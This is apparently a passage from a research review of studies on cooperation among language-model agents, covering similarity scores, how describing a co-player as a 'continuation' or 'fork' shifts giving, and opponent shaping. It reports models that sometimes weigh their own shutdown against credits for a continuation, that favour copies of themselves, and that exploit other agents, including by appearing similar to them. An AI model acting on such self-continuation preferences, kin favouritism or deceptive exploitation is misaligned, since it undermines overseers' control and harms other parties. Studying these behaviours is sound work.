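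Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores for pairs of models from their answers to existing tests, and had the models play each other. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores based on a difficult exam, on which their answers differed, they achieved almost none. When the models instead judged one another's answers and explanations, they rated one another as very similar even on the exam. An exploitative model could therefore gain by appearing similar to the others.

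Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores of the first kind below the contracts tested in *CoopEval* and just above the mediation tested there. That comparison favours similarity scores, because the 72% comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, while *CoopEval*'s figures average over four games and its models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Whether two agents are copies may matter less for cooperation than whether an agent expects its co-player to reason to the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on this expectation and not on whether both were the same model.

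### Giving to a continuation or a stranger

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) varied the description of the co-player more directly. The prompt put a model in a fictional environment where it earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for upkeep. The model chose how to divide tasks and credits between itself and another model, which the prompt described as its continuation, a fork of it, or a model with the same or different weights. If either model's balance fell below zero, the environment would shut that model down.

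GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and valued credits for other models less. It often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The prompt described the two identically apart from the words "continuation" and "fork", so any strategic reason to help one applied equally to the other. Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that the model valued the other agent's outcome in itself.

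Strategic reasons also affected how much the models gave. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when the prompt said that future counterparts would see its choices, and much less when the prompt described an evaluation that would be repeated many times and scored by average credits. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 normally valued credits for almost any counterpart as much as its own, and favoured copies of itself only in the repeated evaluation.

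This generosity depends on who the recipient is. The other model never learned of the choice and did nothing to earn the credits, so the experiment doesn't test whether a payment changes a recipient's behaviour. It does bear on whether points in a prompt are a real incentive. Perrault and Wilder note that nobody knows what models want, and that a model may just be playing the role the prompt suggests. As an alternative to credits, they used the models' tendency to choose some tasks over others. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up credits to do routine data annotation instead of tutoring. Tasks a model tends to choose might serve as payment, though they stress that small changes in framing can alter the models' behaviour dramatically.

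### Language models that learn from play

Language models can also learn from the rewards of a game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned two agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each agent had its own trainable parameters added to the shared base. In each round it produced a single token, such as C or D, and reinforcement learning adjusted those parameters to increase its return.

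When both agents were naive learners, they settled on mutual defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers then turned one into a shaper by adapting SHAPER, the method tested in groups of three to five players. As before, the naive learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after a whole trial, which here was five episodes of 20 rounds. These models have no separate memory, so the shaper's prompt included the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far. This let the shaper track how its opponent was changing.

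The shaper led its opponent into outcomes that the shaper could exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping raised the players' joint reward instead. A shared base model therefore didn't protect the naive learner from exploitation. The two agents started alike but had different learning schedules and information.

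No agent could give another a reward in these games. Such a reward would have trained the agent that received it, as in the earlier experiments with reinforcement learners. But LIO would be hard to apply directly because its gradient depends on differentiating through another agent's update. Garcia Segura and colleagues avoided methods of this kind because they scale poorly to language models.

### Payments between copies

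The studies differ in who met whom, and in what the models were aiming for.

| Study | Players | Goal | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Every combination of six models, including copies | Own points | Contracts and other mechanisms |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Seven agents, apparently all on one model | None stated | The model |
| Kundu and colleagues | One model and a stated score, then pairs of models | Own points | Similarity score |
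| Perrault and Wilder | One model and a described counterpart | Free choice, except in the repeated evaluation | Description of the counterpart, visibility of choices |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Two learners with one base model | Reward in training | Whether one agent was a shaper |

None of these studies reports whether the same payment works differently between copies of one model than between different models. *CoopEval* comes closest because its match-ups include both, but its main scores average over them. With six equally common models, all players run on the same model in one in six two-player games and one in 36 three-player games, so the scores mostly describe mixed groups.

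The b-similarity concept suggests why the difference could matter. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays the other t for cooperating, and a player expects the other to match its change of strategy with probability b. Switching to cooperation then changes its payoff by

-1 + 2b + t(1 - b)

The last term shrinks as b grows, because the player must pay a co-player that also switches. The payment must exceed 1 if b is 0, and 0.67 if b is 0.25. If b is above 0.5, the player cooperates without a payment. If b is 1, the payments cancel, as they do for copies that change together.

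None of this applies unless a model uses the likeness in its reasoning. Without a mechanism, *CoopEval*'s newer models defected almost all the time, even though some of their co-players were copies. Running on the same model didn't produce cooperation by itself, but a stated score could, even when it came from coin tosses.
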